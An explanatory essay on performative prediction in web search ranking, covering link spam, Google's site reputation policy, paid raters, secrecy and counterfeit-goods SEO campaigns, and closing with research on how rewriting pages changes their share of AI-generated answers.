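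Delay alone seems to do less harm than persistence that adds to the feedback. Brown and colleagues also consider k groups of people, where one group responds to the current model, the next to the model before it, and so on. Retraining still converges under the original condition, ρ < 1, but more slowly. A company can instead wait k rounds between retrainings, until every group responds to the current model. This may take fewer retrainings, but in their simulations of loan applicants it always took more rounds in total.

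In one of those simulations, three groups started with identical data and differed only in how soon they reacted. The fastest group received 2.37% more favourable predictions than the slowest over the first ten rounds. On the web, a publisher with full-time SEO staff might have a similar advantage over a one-person shop whose pages are just as good.

In *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation* (Li and Wai, 2021), the company and the people responding to its model both adjust gradually. In each round, only some people notice the new model, and they slightly improve their existing response. The company makes a small correction after each new data point. With suitable step sizes and weak enough feedback, the model still approaches the stable one, and the expected squared distance between them shrinks in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of rounds.

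### Old links and inherited reputations

A publisher pays for a link once, and the link may stay in place for years, but it stops helping the publisher's ranking when Google starts ignoring it. Google warns in its guide to spam updates that a site can't regain the ranking benefit of such links by cleaning up, because the benefit came from the links. For other kinds of spam, Google's automated systems may take months to detect that a site now follows the rules. A site's ranking can therefore depend on what it did under earlier rankers as well as what it does today.

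Site owners often can't delete old links to their sites, because other people control the pages the links are on. In October 2012, six months after Penguin's launch, Google introduced a disavow tool, which lets an owner upload a list of links for Google to disregard. The links stay on the web, but Google can leave them out of the data it uses to rank the site. While Penguin ran only rarely, the tool could not speed up a site's recovery by much.

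A website's reputation can also outlast the organisation that earned it. Suppose the Leeds sewing club closes and stops paying for its domain name, but schools and libraries still link to the address. A casino could buy the name cheaply and put gambling pages there, and a ranker that counted the old links would treat them as recommendations of the casino. A search for unusual linking patterns might find nothing wrong, because people originally made every link in good faith. The ranker would need to detect that the site's owner or subject had changed.

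PPC Land's *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30* (2026) dates Google's rule against expired domain abuse to 5 March 2024. Google announced it alongside policies on scaled content and on renting out established sites, which it calls "site reputation abuse". In that last case, the original owner can keep the site while renting it out.

### Renting a good name

Google began enforcing the site reputation policy on 6 May 2024. Human reviewers imposed the penalties because Google had not yet built the policy into its ranking algorithm. Forbes removed its coupon directory that month. In September, Google published examples of what the policy prohibited, including payday-loan reviews on an education site and casino rankings on a medical site.

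Google at first made an exception for sections that the host site closely supervised. It removed the exception in November 2024, reasoning that a host's involvement doesn't change the purpose of the content. A newspaper could now face a penalty for its coupon pages even if it edited them carefully.

Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) warned publishers that moving penalised pages to another part of the same domain would not solve the problem and might look like an attempt to get round the rules. Moving them to another established site would clear the original host, because the offence is defined by the use of a particular site's reputation.

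The European Commission opened its inquiry in November 2025 under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that regulates the largest online platforms. Stanciuc reports that a company that breaches it can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover. By May 2026 Google had offered to change how it applied the policy to news sites, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google May Adjust Its Site Reputation Abuse Policy For EU News Sites* (2026). In July the Commission fined Google €890 million in a separate case about favouring its own services, which made the threat of another fine more credible.

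In August, for searchers in Europe, Google replaced the penalties with the option of ranking a rented section separately from its host. Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) said that the separation would happen gradually, and that eligible sites could take a dispute to mediation after asking Google to reconsider. Google still objected to a reading of the law that it considered too broad, and did not say in its announcement that the Commission had closed the case. PPC Land noted that Google had not named a mediator or explained which sites were eligible.

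The European method deals with memory more directly than a penalty does. It separates the rented section from the newspaper so that the newspaper's reputation doesn't pass to it, whereas a penalty leaves that reputation in the data and subtracts from the result. If separation works well, a coupon page can still rank on its own merits but gains nothing from the newspaper's name. PPC Land suggests that both methods may leave a page in much the same position. But Google gave no timetable for the separation, and a coupon company could earn a good deal from a newspaper's reputation while it waits.

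### When publishers' response changes

Even without memory, the same ranker can produce different responses in different years, because D itself can change. Once machines could write pages for almost nothing, it became profitable to compete for queries that would never have earned back what a content farm paid a writer.

In the link example, with a spam strength of a = 1, retraining settles at a weight of about 0.682 and a loss of 0.32. Suppose spam then becomes cheaper and a rises to 3. If the company keeps the same weight, its loss jumps to 2.05. If it keeps retraining on the latest data, the weights alternate without end, because a has crossed the boundary at 2, above which retraining no longer settles.

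If the feedback stays weak, the convergence theorem still helps. After a single change in D, retraining simply converges to the new stable model. If D keeps changing, suppose the stable model moves by at most v in each round. Retraining multiplies the company's distance from it by at most ρ, and the move adds at most v. In the long run the company is therefore no further away than

v / (1 − ρ)

Retraining no longer settles, but it follows the moving target at a limited distance. The company lags by at most two rounds' worth of movement when ρ = 0.5, and may lag by up to twenty when ρ = 0.95.

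Like the original, Brown and colleagues' theorem is limited by its assumption that the transition map is fixed. Zrnic and colleagues assume that each side's loss function stays the same, which fails if the cost of spam falls. Farina and Perdomo describe a 2026 model by Jaewook Lee and Tijana Zrnic in which part of the data responds to the deployed predictor and the rest drifts for outside reasons. Lee and Zrnic's model suits a news site whose readers' interests change with events. It fits cheap writing less well, because cheap writing changes how publishers respond to the ranker.

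Farina and Perdomo's result on stable mixtures needs the fewest assumptions. In its history-dependent version, each round's data may depend in any way on every model deployed so far, and the rule for how they depend may change every round. They prove that a no-regret method produces a "performatively stable sequence", meaning that the company's average loss over T rounds is at most Regret(T)/T above that of the best single model on the same data. The proof is almost unchanged because it compares models only on data that have already arrived.

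The theorem does not guarantee that the models or the data will converge. A stable mixture also loses some of its practical meaning when the web has memory and drift. If D is fixed, a company can redeploy an old model from the mixture and expect the same kind of data as before, but on a changing web, a ranker from 2012 would be ranking the pages of 2026.

Matching the best single model also becomes easier as the web changes. Suppose an outcome is 0 for 1,000 rounds and then 1 for the next 1,000. The best fixed forecast is ½, with an average squared loss of 0.25. A company that forecasts the average of all past outcomes has about the same loss, so it meets the guarantee, even though its forecast only reaches ½ by the end. A company that repeated the latest outcome would make one mistake in 2,000 rounds.

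Averaging over a long history therefore prevents the company from overreacting when feedback is strong and spammers react sharply to every change. But when there is drift, such as a new technology changing what spammers can do, it keeps the company fitting its ranker to an outdated web. Navboost's 13-month window of clicks is one compromise between a long history and a short one, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it is a good one.

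## If a ranking did settle, would it be a good one?

A ranking can settle and still be bad. In the two-page click example, the worse page could keep first place forever. The harm from settling on such a ranking depends on how far the stable model is from the performatively optimal one.

### How far a stable model can be from the best one

Perdomo and colleagues give some reassurance in their Theorem 4.3. As in the convergence theorem, the loss must be γ-strongly convex and the distribution map ε-sensitive. The loss must also change by at most L for each unit of change in the data. The distance between any stable model and any optimal one is then at most

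2Lε/γ

To see why, suppose the two models are a distance d apart. The stable model minimizes the loss on its own data, and that loss has curvature at least γ, so the optimal model's loss on the same data is higher by at least γd²/2. But when each model is evaluated on its own data, the optimal model's loss is no higher than the stable model's. Switching from the stable model's data to the optimal model's own data must therefore lower the optimal model's loss by at least γd²/2. The two sets of data are at most εd apart, so the switch can lower the loss by at most Lεd. Therefore γd²/2 is at most Lεd, and dividing both by γd/2 gives the bound.

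Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) replied in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that a stable model can still be terrible. Their Proposition 2.1 shows that the only stable model can have the highest performative risk of any model, by an arbitrarily large margin.

A version of their example involves repair guides. Let θ, between 0 and 10, be the weight a ranker gives to such guides, and let z be the number of guides on the web, in thousands. Publishers respond to the weight by writing z = 0.75θ. The company's loss is

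½θ² − θz = ½(θ − z)² − ½z²

The first term on the right penalises a mismatch between the weight and the supply of guides. The second is the benefit to searchers of having guides to read.

Retraining treats z as fixed, so it can only match the weight to the supply. If the company starts at 10, its best policy is to stay there, but when it retrains, it finds 7,500 guides and lowers the weight to 7.5. Publishers then write fewer guides, so it lowers the weight to 5.6, then to 4.2, and eventually to 0, when nobody writes any. Each new weight is the best fit to the latest data, but the loss on the data that follow rises from −25 to −14 to −8 and finally to 0, the worst possible value.

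Theorem 4.3 still holds here. The loss changes by up to 10 per unit of z, so L is 10. With γ equal to 1, the bound is 2 × 10 × 0.75, or 15. But weights between 0 and 10 can't be more than 10 apart, so a bound of 15 excludes none of them. In this example, the stable model is the worst one whenever ρ is above ½. Retraining converges to the stable model whenever ρ is below 1, so it converges to the worst model when ρ is between ½ and 1. If publishers responded more weakly, with z = 0.25θ, a weight of 0 would be the best choice.

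### The best weight on links

The gap is much smaller in the link example. With a = 3, the stable weight is 0.4045, with a loss of 0.5955, and the optimal weight is ⅓, with a loss of 5/9, or about 0.556. The stable weight solves the first of these equations, and the optimal weight, which minimizes (1 − θ)² + a²θ⁴, solves the second:

θ = 1 / (1 + a²θ²)

θ = 1 / (1 + 2a²θ²)

The only difference is the factor of 2. The optimal ranker treats link spam as if its variance were twice what the data show, because a higher weight on links both lets existing spam affect the ranking more and attracts new spam.

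The company's tests would make the optimal weight look too low. When the weight is ⅓, spam makes up half the variance in links, so the least-squares weight is ½. An engineer who tried ½ on the existing pages would see the loss fall from 0.556 to 0.5 and would probably launch the change. Publishers would then buy more links, and the loss would rise to 0.81. Google's live experiments could mislead its engineers in the same way, since most publishers react only after the full launch.

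Miller and colleagues propose that a company first estimate how the data respond to its model, then choose the model with the lowest predicted loss. In the link example, a company could do this after one round if it knew the form of the spam rule, which nobody knows on the real web. At a weight of 0.4045, the company would measure a spam variance of about 1.47, work out that a is 3, and calculate the optimal weight.

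All this would lower the loss by about 7%. In this example, the stable weight's loss is never more than about 10% above the optimum, however strong the spam is, so a search company might reasonably decide not to bother. It would have more to gain where its ranker affects whether useful pages exist, as with the repair guides.

### Has Google held back on purpose?

Google's staff have often said that links matter less than they used to. Search Engine Land's *Links are not a top 3 Google Search ranking factor* reported that Google's Gary Illyes said links had not been among the three most important factors "for some time". TheDomains (2024) reported that he later told a conference in Bulgaria, "Over the years we've made links less important."

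A falling weight on links doesn't show that Google anticipated publishers' reactions. Ordinary retraining also lowers that weight when spam gets worse or better signals become available, and Search Engine Land credits advances in language understanding for the decline. A weight lower than the current data justify would be evidence of foresight, but only Google could check that. Google also has an interest in saying that links matter little, because publishers buy more links when they think links matter more. One commenter quoted by TheDomains called Illyes's statement "patently false".

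The trial exhibit on clicks is better evidence because Google's worry that clicks are easy to manipulate concerns how people would respond to the ranker. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) similarly argues that "likes" on a social network deserve a low weight if they are easy to fake, even if they predict quality well today. But the exhibit doesn't show whether Google limited its use of clicks by the right amount. Outside measurements of result quality don't show this either, because they can't include rankers that Google never deployed.

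### Rewarding real work

In the link example, publishers respond to the ranker only with spam. Real publishers can also make better pages. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, work out when a scoring rule can reward real effort even though the evaluator sees only the results. Their main example is a student who can study, cheat on a test or copy homework.

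Suppose the same numbers apply to the sewing-machine shop in Leeds. An hour spent padding its buying guide raises the page's text score by 3, and an hour spent swapping links raises its link score by 3. An hour spent testing machines and writing up the results raises both by 2, because other sites link to useful tests. Testing is not the fastest way to raise either score.

If the ranker gives text three times the weight of links, an hour of padding earns 9 points and an hour of testing earns 8, so the owner will choose padding. If the weights are equal, testing earns 4 points and padding earns 3. Testing is the best use of the owner's time as long as neither weight is more than twice the other.

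Kleinberg and Raghavan consider every rule under which a better signal never lowers the score. They prove that such a rule can reward an activity unless some mix of other activities produces signals at least as good in less time, and that if any such rule works, so does a simple weighted sum. In the shop's case, faking the results of an hour's testing takes 80 minutes, split evenly between padding and link swapping, so a rule can still reward testing. If a language model makes padding ten times faster, the same fakery takes 44 minutes, and no choice of weights can reward testing. The company would then need a new signal that fakery doesn't raise, or a penalty for suspicious links, which the theorem doesn't cover because more links could lower the score.

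Page speed is a ranking signal that mostly rewards real improvements. According to Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency, Google's standard for a good page requires the main content to appear within 2.5 seconds and the page to respond to a click within 200 milliseconds. The obvious way to meet this standard is to make the page faster, which readers also like. But an owner could speed up a page by deleting photographs that buyers need, which would serve readers a little worse.

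Honest SEO, such as writing a clear title, helps both the ranker and the reader. But padding is wasteful even when nobody is trying to deceive. If longer reviews tend to rank higher, a careful reviewer of sewing machines may add 500 words on their history, which takes time to write and makes the verdict harder to find.

In the model of *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), people just below a cut-off prefer easy manipulation that might fail to harder improvement that is sure to work. If the same is true of search, the owner of a page in eleventh place, just off the first page of results, would be especially tempted to buy a few links. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) describes a model by Harris and colleagues in which improvements carry over to later rounds but gaming doesn't, so the evaluator can encourage a wider range of useful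 behaviour.

### What defences cost honest publishers

Defences against gaming can hurt people who have done nothing wrong. Milli and colleagues measure this harm as "social burden", the average effort or expense a deserving person would need to be accepted. They prove that, under a broad class of assumptions about that effort or expense, an institution always increases this burden when it makes its original rule more accurate by accounting for gaming.

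Suppose a search engine gives each page a score equal to its chance of being good and shows pages that score at least 0.5. A place in the results is worth £200 a month to a page's owner, and raising the score by 0.1 costs £100 a month without making the page any better. Owners of pages that start at 0.3 or above can then afford to buy their way in. If the search engine raises the threshold to 0.7, only owners of pages that start at 0.5 or above can afford to reach it, so the results contain the same pages as they would if nobody gamed the score. But the owner of a page that starts at 0.55, which met the old threshold for free, now has to spend £150 a month to get a place worth £200.

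Small sites may suffer more. If raising a score costs a one-person shop twice as much as a company with SEO staff, a shop that starts at 0.55 would have to pay £300 for a place worth £200, so it gives up. Milli and colleagues prove that when two groups differ only in their costs, the gap between what their deserving members must spend to qualify never shrinks as the required score rises. The gap also grows if one group's deserving members start with lower scores, as good new sites probably do because few people have linked to them yet. Milli and colleagues found this difference in US credit data, where Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did.

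Their model accepts or rejects each person separately, while pages compete for a limited number of places in a ranking. That competition could increase the burden on publishers. If ten shops each spend £150 a month on the same tricks, their order may not change.

Filters demote some honest sites by mistake. If a filter wrongly flagged 1.3% of good sites, the rate Ntoulas and colleagues reported for pages, it would demote about 13,000 of every million. For the Leeds shop, a mistaken fall from second place to ninth would cost £560 a month.

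Good pages also drop in the rankings when Google's helpful content system demotes a whole site, and the owner may then pay for a fix that doesn't work. Practical Ecommerce's *Google's EEAT Done Right* reported that many marketers promised to reverse such losses by improving a site's "EEAT", although Google had not offered this as a way to recover.

### Invented authors

EEAT stands for experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trustworthiness, qualities that Google tells its human raters to look for. Google also told site owners, in a passage quoted by Search Engine Roundtable, that sites that clearly showed who had created their content were probably "on a path to success". Search Engine Land's *The myth of manufacturing author E-E-A-T* complained that SEO advisers had reduced this to adding an author profile page. Such a profile fails Kleinberg and Raghavan's test because someone can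 invent an expert in minutes rather than spend years becoming one.

Fake experts are a more serious problem than most spam because they can corrupt the loss. In the link example, raters supply each page's true quality, y. Suppose the publishers who buy the most links also invent the most convincing authors, so that raters give a page y + 0.5u, where u is the same noise that drives link spam. With a = 3, the stable weight on links rises from 0.4045 to about 0.52. The loss the company measures falls from 0.60 to 0.33, so its ranker seems much better, but the loss measured against true quality rises to 0.89. Even a performatively optimal ranker could be bad if raters' scores were wrong in this way.

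*Named* (Waugh, 2026) listed more than 50 invented experts who had featured over 1,000 times in the British press. *Fake experts expose trust risks for journalists and PRs* (Communicate Magazine, 2026) linked the findings to SEO campaigns that supply fabricated commentary to make brands more visible in search. *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated* (Waugh, 2026) identified another invented expert, an art therapist, as the "expert in residence" of a website that sells art materials.

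Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026), in *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*, investigated a company that bought established news sites and ran them with AI and fake writers. Its owners said the sites got 50 million page views a month. The sites already had good reputations when the company bought them, so this traffic doesn't show that fake writers raise a page's ranking.

Language models make such people easy to invent, but they are sometimes easy to spot because the models reuse names. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for pairs of fictional experts and characters, and 23% of its answers included both "Elena Vasquez" and "Marcus Chen". A web search for the two names together found 460 pages. Some were fiction, but a website about volcanoes presented the pair as its team of experts. A clinic's staff page showed another Elena Vasquez,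 with a stock photo as her portrait.

In early October 2026, Google updated its advice for site owners to warn that inventing names, credentials or portraits to make content look like the work of human experts was "a form of deception" and a sign of a low-quality page. Southern (2026) noted in *Google Adds Fake Author Warning To Helpful Content Guidance* that Google's guidelines for raters already described this kind of deception. Schwartz (2026) recalled in *Google Warns Against Deceptive Authorship Information* that Google had previously told him it wasn't worried about fake authors.

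The warning will be hard to enforce, because the clues that expose invented authors don't last. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a later model, never produced the Vasquez and Chen pair in the same 30-prompt test. Investigators can trace a stock photograph to its source, but they can't do this with a newly generated face because no earlier copy exists.

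## What kept the signals usable?

Billions of people still rely on web search after almost three decades of spam, partly because most searches aren't worth spamming. Nobody earns much by misleading a person who wants a library's opening hours. But people also search for drugs, loans and handbags, and search companies have had to defend their signals for those searches. They have paid people to judge results, kept engineers in charge of the ranking formula, hidden how it works and penalized individual sites.

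### Paid judges

Google has said it uses about 16,000 outside raters. A rater receives a query, a location and a result, and scores the result on two scales. The "Page Quality" scale runs from Lowest to Highest and covers the page's purpose, its author and the site's reputation, which the rater looks up elsewhere. The "Needs Met" scale runs from Fails to Meet to Fully Meets and covers how well the result helps someone who typed that query. A scholarly history of the treadle sewing machine might score well on Page Quality but badly on Needs Met for the query "treadle belt size".

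Single ratings are noisy, but Google compares rankers on averages. Suppose a new ranker improves the average rating by half a point on a 100-point scale, while the change on individual queries has a standard deviation of 10 points. With n queries, the standard error of the average is 10/√n, so a test with 1,600 queries has a standard error of a quarter of a point, just small enough to tell the improvement from chance. Google counted 719,326 search quality tests in 2023, or about 150 for each change it launched, though it didn't say how many ratings a test involved.

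The raters' work is cheap compared with what Google earns from search. At the start of 2023, some American raters won a rise to about $14.50 an hour, according to the Alphabet Workers Union. If all 16,000 raters earned that for 20 hours a week, their wages would total about $240 million a year. Google's revenue from search advertising in 2023 was about $175 billion.

Even 16,000 raters see only a small part of the web. If each rater scored 10,000 results a year and no two scored the same page, they would cover 160 million pages, or about one in 600 in an index of 100 billion. Pages that rank well are more likely to be rated, but their publishers still can't choose the rater or the day.

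The link example shows why even a small supply of ratings matters. Suppose the company had no raters and trained on its own ranker's scores, θx. Least squares would then return the weight the company already had, whatever it was, so every weight would be stable, including the terrible ones. Now suppose raters score one page in ten, chosen at random, and the ranker's own scores fill in the rest. The new weight is

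θ′ = 0.1 / (1 + a²θ²) + 0.9θ

Setting θ′ equal to θ gives θ = 1 / (1 + a²θ²), the same resting point as if raters had scored every page. With a = 3, retraining converges slowly to 0.4045 instead of swinging endlessly.

But real raters don't see a random sample, and they are rarely experts. A rater can see that a guide to treadle belts is clear and names its author, but probably can't tell whether the belt sizes are right.

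Methods built on outside judgement are the best evidence that it helps. TrustRank used 178 hand-picked sites to clear spam from the top of AltaVista's index, and Panda began with raters' answers about trust. Randomised rankings could also supply some independent data, but only about what people click.

### Engineers in charge of the formula

In 2008 Anand Rajaraman, who taught data mining at Stanford, wrote on his blog about a conversation with Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research. Norvig said that Google's best machine-learned ranker matched and sometimes beat the hand-built formula on the company's own measures, but Google still used the formula. He suggested this was partly hubris, since the engineers who had built the formula believed they could beat a machine, and partly worry that a learned model might fail catastrophically on queries very different from its training data.

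Spam makes that worry more serious, because spammers have a reason to look for pages that the model has never seen and will overrate. A ranker trained on reviews where longer ones tend to be better might give top marks to a 50,000-word review written by a program, whereas an engineer would probably have limited how much length could count.

Antitrust evidence from 2025 suggests that Google kept to this approach for most of its signals. In a trial exhibit from the US Department of Justice, a Google engineer said the company builds signals by hand so that it knows what to fix when something breaks. The engineer thought this gave Google an advantage over Microsoft, whose complex learned functions were harder to repair. Google combines raw signals into top-level ones in stages, so an engineer can trace a bad result back through each stage, even if some parts are learned models.

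The S-shaped curves that Google's engineers use also limit what a spammer can gain from any one signal. Suppose a page with x links gets a link score of

1 / (1 + e^(−(x − 50)/10))

Going from 50 links to 60 raises the score from 0.50 to 0.73, but going from 100 to 110 raises it by only 0.004. A spammer who can afford 10,000 links therefore gains almost nothing from the last 9,900. But the curve is steepest in the middle, at 50 links, where each extra link adds two and a half times as much as it would if the score rose in a straight line from 0 to 1 over 100 links. This gives an honest shop close to the threshold more reason to buy a few.

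Hand control can't be the whole explanation, because Google added learned components such as RankBrain and RankEmbed and search didn't collapse. A comparison with Bing weakly supports the engineer's view, since Bevendorff and colleagues found more affiliate links in Bing's product review results than in Google's. But Bing also has far less click data, and publishers mostly optimise for Google. The engineer was also speaking for a company with an interest in how the court saw its technology. Norvig's account is less self-serving, but it reached the public second-hand.

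### Secrecy

When Google announced Penguin in 2012, it said it was withholding the signals so as not to "give people a way to game our search results". It made the same argument in court in January 2026, in an affidavit that Search Engine Roundtable quoted as saying "Fighting spam depends on obscurity."

When a company keeps its ranker secret, publishers still respond to it, but they rely on guesses that may be wrong in ways that hurt the company. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the "price of opacity" as a classifier's error rate when people have to learn it from examples, minus its error rate when the company publishes it.

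Suppose pages have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and those that start at 50 or above are good. An owner can raise a page's score by up to 20 points and will do so if that gets it into the results. A company that allows for this sets its threshold at 70, while one that ignores gaming sets it at 50. The table shows the share of all pages that each company would misjudge.

| Threshold | Published | Secret, owners guess 5 too low | Secret, owners guess 5 too high |
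|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0% | 20% | 5% |
| 50 | 20% | 0% | 15% |

When the company publishes a threshold of 70, owners of good pages raise their scores to 70 and are accepted, while owners of bad pages can't raise theirs that far. If the threshold is unpublished and owners think it is 65, those with good pages below 65 raise their scores only to 65, and those between 65 and 70 do nothing because they think they already qualify. The company then rejects every good page that started between 50 and 70.

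With a threshold of 50, secrecy helps. If the company publishes the threshold, owners of bad pages that start at 30 or above raise their scores enough to get in. If owners think it is 45, they don't raise their scores enough, and the company makes no mistakes. Secrecy is most useful to a company that hasn't allowed for gaming, and it can badly hurt one that has.

Ghalme and colleagues show in Theorem 2 that the price of opacity is positive, meaning secrecy adds more errors than it corrects, if secrecy changes the outcome for a share of people more than twice the published classifier's error rate. Secrecy can correct only the mistakes that the company would have made in the open, so the corrections can't exceed that error rate. If secrecy changes more than twice that many outcomes, over half of the changes must be new mistakes.

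The researchers also simulated loan applicants using 20,222 records from the lending site Prosper. Each applicant learned the lender's rule from a sample of other people's results. Secrecy lowered the lender's accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants saw few examples, and still by about 4 when each saw 4,096. The lender used a method designed to withstand gaming, so the result is weak evidence about lenders that don't. With few examples, the lender turned down roughly half of the deserving applicants who would have succeeded under an open rule.

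People with fewer contacts saw fewer examples and did worse. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes related work in which groups with unequal access to examples get unequal results. In search, an SEO agency can compare hundreds of clients' rankings, while the Leeds shop knows little beyond its own.

People can also learn from a company's past rules. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) studies people who can't see the current classifier and respond to a weighted average of earlier ones, with the weight multiplied by γ for each step back. Hiding the classifier can multiply the upper limit on the company's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. When the company fixes an error, people keep responding to the old rule for a while, so the fix doesn't work as planned. This is a worst-case result, but a publisher who copies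 last year's top page is in a similar position to the people in the study.

### Leaks and court orders

In May 2024, outsiders published about 2,500 pages of Google's internal documentation, which listed some 14,000 attributes that its systems could store about pages, links and users. Google confirmed that the documents were genuine but warned against reading them out of context. The documents didn't show which attributes the ranker used or how it weighted them.

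If the list of signals had needed to stay secret, results should have got worse after it leaked. Robertson and colleagues happened to measure the quality of the sites Google returned in March and September 2024, before and after the leak, and found no collapse. This is only mild evidence against the strongest claims for secrecy, because Google also changed its ranker in those months, and a list of signals without weights is much less useful to a spammer than a list of scores.

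The US remedies order would give competitors actual scores, including each page's spam score. The US Department of Justice argued that competitors could have index data without undue risk of reverse engineering. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked the court to suspend the data sharing in the meantime. In *Why we’re appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, Mulholland (2026) emphasised users' privacy and rivals' incentive to build their own products, but did not make the argument about spam, which is in the affidavit.

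Judge Amit Mehta refused the suspension in May, but Google can ask again. MediaPost's *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order* reports that he thought the request premature because nobody yet knew the licence terms, the safeguards or which companies would qualify. Both sides have appealed, and Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that they jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google has also complained that the enforcers' proposals for carrying out the order go beyond what the court intended.

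In July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to share anonymised ranking, query, click and view data with other search engines from January 2027 (Davison, 2026, *Europe requires Google to share data*). Recipients, including AI chatbots, will get daily records for five years at prices based on cost. Google tried to remove most of the unique queries from the data but failed (Rijo, 2026, *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*).

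The two orders pose different risks. Anyone can already see Google's rankings by searching, so a spammer who obtained the European data would mainly gain a much larger set of examples. A publisher who obtained spam scores could see how close a page was to detection, edit the page, check the score of a similar page and repeat. A one-time copy of the scores would soon go out of date, however.

### Penalties and seizures

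A search company can also act against a site without changing its ranker. When Google's reviewers impose a manual penalty, they demote or remove some or all of a site and notify the owner, who can fix the problem and ask for reconsideration. A reviewer can decide that one network of blogs is a scheme without finding a signal that separates such networks from honest blogs across the web. But people can examine only a limited number of sites. Google sent about 4 million notices of manual penalties a year in 2018 and 2019, and one site could receive several.

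In *Search + Seizure*, Wang, Der and colleagues studied how well such measures worked against sellers of counterfeit luxury goods. From November 2013 to July 2014, they ran 100 Google queries a day for each of 16 categories, such as Louis Vuitton and sunglasses, and examined the top 100 results. They found 2.8 million poisoned results, which sent shoppers to 7,484 stores through about 27,000 "doorway" sites, most of them hacked. They traced over half of these results to 52 campaigns.

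The researchers also estimated sales from the stores' order numbers, which ran in sequence. Every week or so they started an order, noted its number and left before paying. The difference between two numbers showed how many orders customers had started in between. This overstates sales, because some customers also left before paying, but it shows when business rose or fell.

Sales generally rose and fell with a campaign's presence in search results, which suggests that demotion can work. The largest campaign, KEY, lost most of its results in December 2013. Its orders fell, and its stores later stopped processing payments. The researchers couldn't tell whether Google had demoted the pages, warning labels had put shoppers off, or the campaign had stopped trying. Another campaign, MOONKIS, had almost no results in the top 10 for most of March 2014 but hundreds in the top 100, and its orders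 held steady, so pushing a seller off the first page may not be enough to reduce its sales.

Google marked only 2.5% of the sellers' poisoned results with the warning "This site may be hacked", and took between 13 and 32 days on average to label a doorway. It usually labelled only a site's home page, even when the poisoned result was another page on the site. Labelling those other pages too would have increased the number of labels by 49%, but would still have left more than 96% of the poisoned results unmarked.

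Brand owners went to court and seized almost 40,000 store domain names in about two years, but the researchers saw only 290 seizures among the stores in their data, or 3.9% of those stores. The seized stores had typically been open for about two months. The campaigns redirected shoppers from 187 of the 290 to new stores, on average within 7 days when one law firm handled the seizure and within 15 days when the other did. Brand owners later seized 81 of the replacements.

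A penalty deters a counterfeit seller only if it comes before the store has earned back the cost of replacing it. A new domain cost a few dollars, while seizing one cost 50 to 100 times as much. One store selling fake Chanel bags received 93,509 visits in July and August 2014 and took one order for roughly every 151 visits, or about ten orders a day. If a bag sold for $250 and cost $20 to make, a single completed sale would pay for many new domains.

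Wang and colleagues recommended acting against whole campaigns instead of single sites. They also bought goods from 16 stores in 12 campaigns and found that just three banks processed the payments. Pressure on those banks might have hurt many campaigns at once, but the researchers didn't test this.

Google's own totals make its defences look much stronger, but they don't show how much spam got through. Google reported finding 25 billion spammy pages a day in 2019 and 40 billion in 2020. The increase could mean that spammers made more pages, that Google crawled more of them or that its filters improved. If the 40 billion were 99% of all spam pages, Google missed about 400 million a day, and if they were 80%, it missed 10 billion.

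Google has also said that it keeps more than 99% of searches free of spam. That figure is a share of all searches, but Google uses its own systems to determine what counts as spam. An average over all searches can also hide high rates of spam in a few categories. In the five categories that counterfeiters targeted most successfully, between 31% and 42% of the top 100 results were poisoned at the worst point.

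### Less spam, more time or better data?

Filters and penalties can reduce how strongly publishers respond to the ranker, which the convergence theorem calls sensitivity. In the link example with a = 3, the company has to remove just over 56% of the spam's variance to bring a below 2, where retraining settles. At that point the loss is about 0.50, compared with 0.60 at the resting weight for a = 3. An imperfect filter can therefore help a lot. The labels and seizures in the counterfeit market fell far short of the 56% threshold, and the share of spam that Google's automatic filters remove is unknown. S-shaped curves also reduce publishers' response, by making large amounts of spam a waste of money.

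Secrecy mostly delays spam. Suppose publishers can't see the weight on links, and in each round they move their guess halfway towards the true weight. With a = 3, retraining now settles because publishers no longer overreact to each change, but it settles at 0.4045, with exactly as much spam as if they had known the weight. Secrecy would lower spam permanently only if publishers never worked out the weight or gave up trying. Engineers can also delay spam by quickly repairing a broken signal, but the spammers who broke it will look for another one to exploit.

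Raters supply data from outside the loop, and the other defences depend on them because a company without an independent judgement of quality can't tell whether a filter is removing spam or good pages. In the example with invented authors, cutting spam to a = 2 would lower the loss measured against true quality only from 0.89 to 0.77. With honest ratings and no filter, the loss at the resting weight is 0.60.

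## Does the same thing happen to language models that learn from the web?

A language model is a program trained to predict the next word in a text, and much of its training text comes from the web. Many chatbots also search the web before answering, as do Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above some search results. Publishers can therefore influence a model's answers, and a model's output can end up on pages that it later trains on or retrieves.

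### Writing for AI answers

In *GEO*, Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) coined the term "generative engine optimisation" for changing a page to make it more prominent in AI answers. They built a benchmark of 10,000 queries and used 1,000 of them to test nine ways of rewriting a page. For each query, GPT-3.5 wrote an answer from Google's top five results. They then measured each page's share of the answer by counting the words in the sentences that cited it, with more weight on sentences near the start.

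The average share was 19.3% before any rewriting. Adding quotations to a page raised its share to 27.2%, a gain of 41%, and adding statistics raised it to 25.2%. Keyword stuffing, long a common tactic among web spammers, lowered it to 17.7%.

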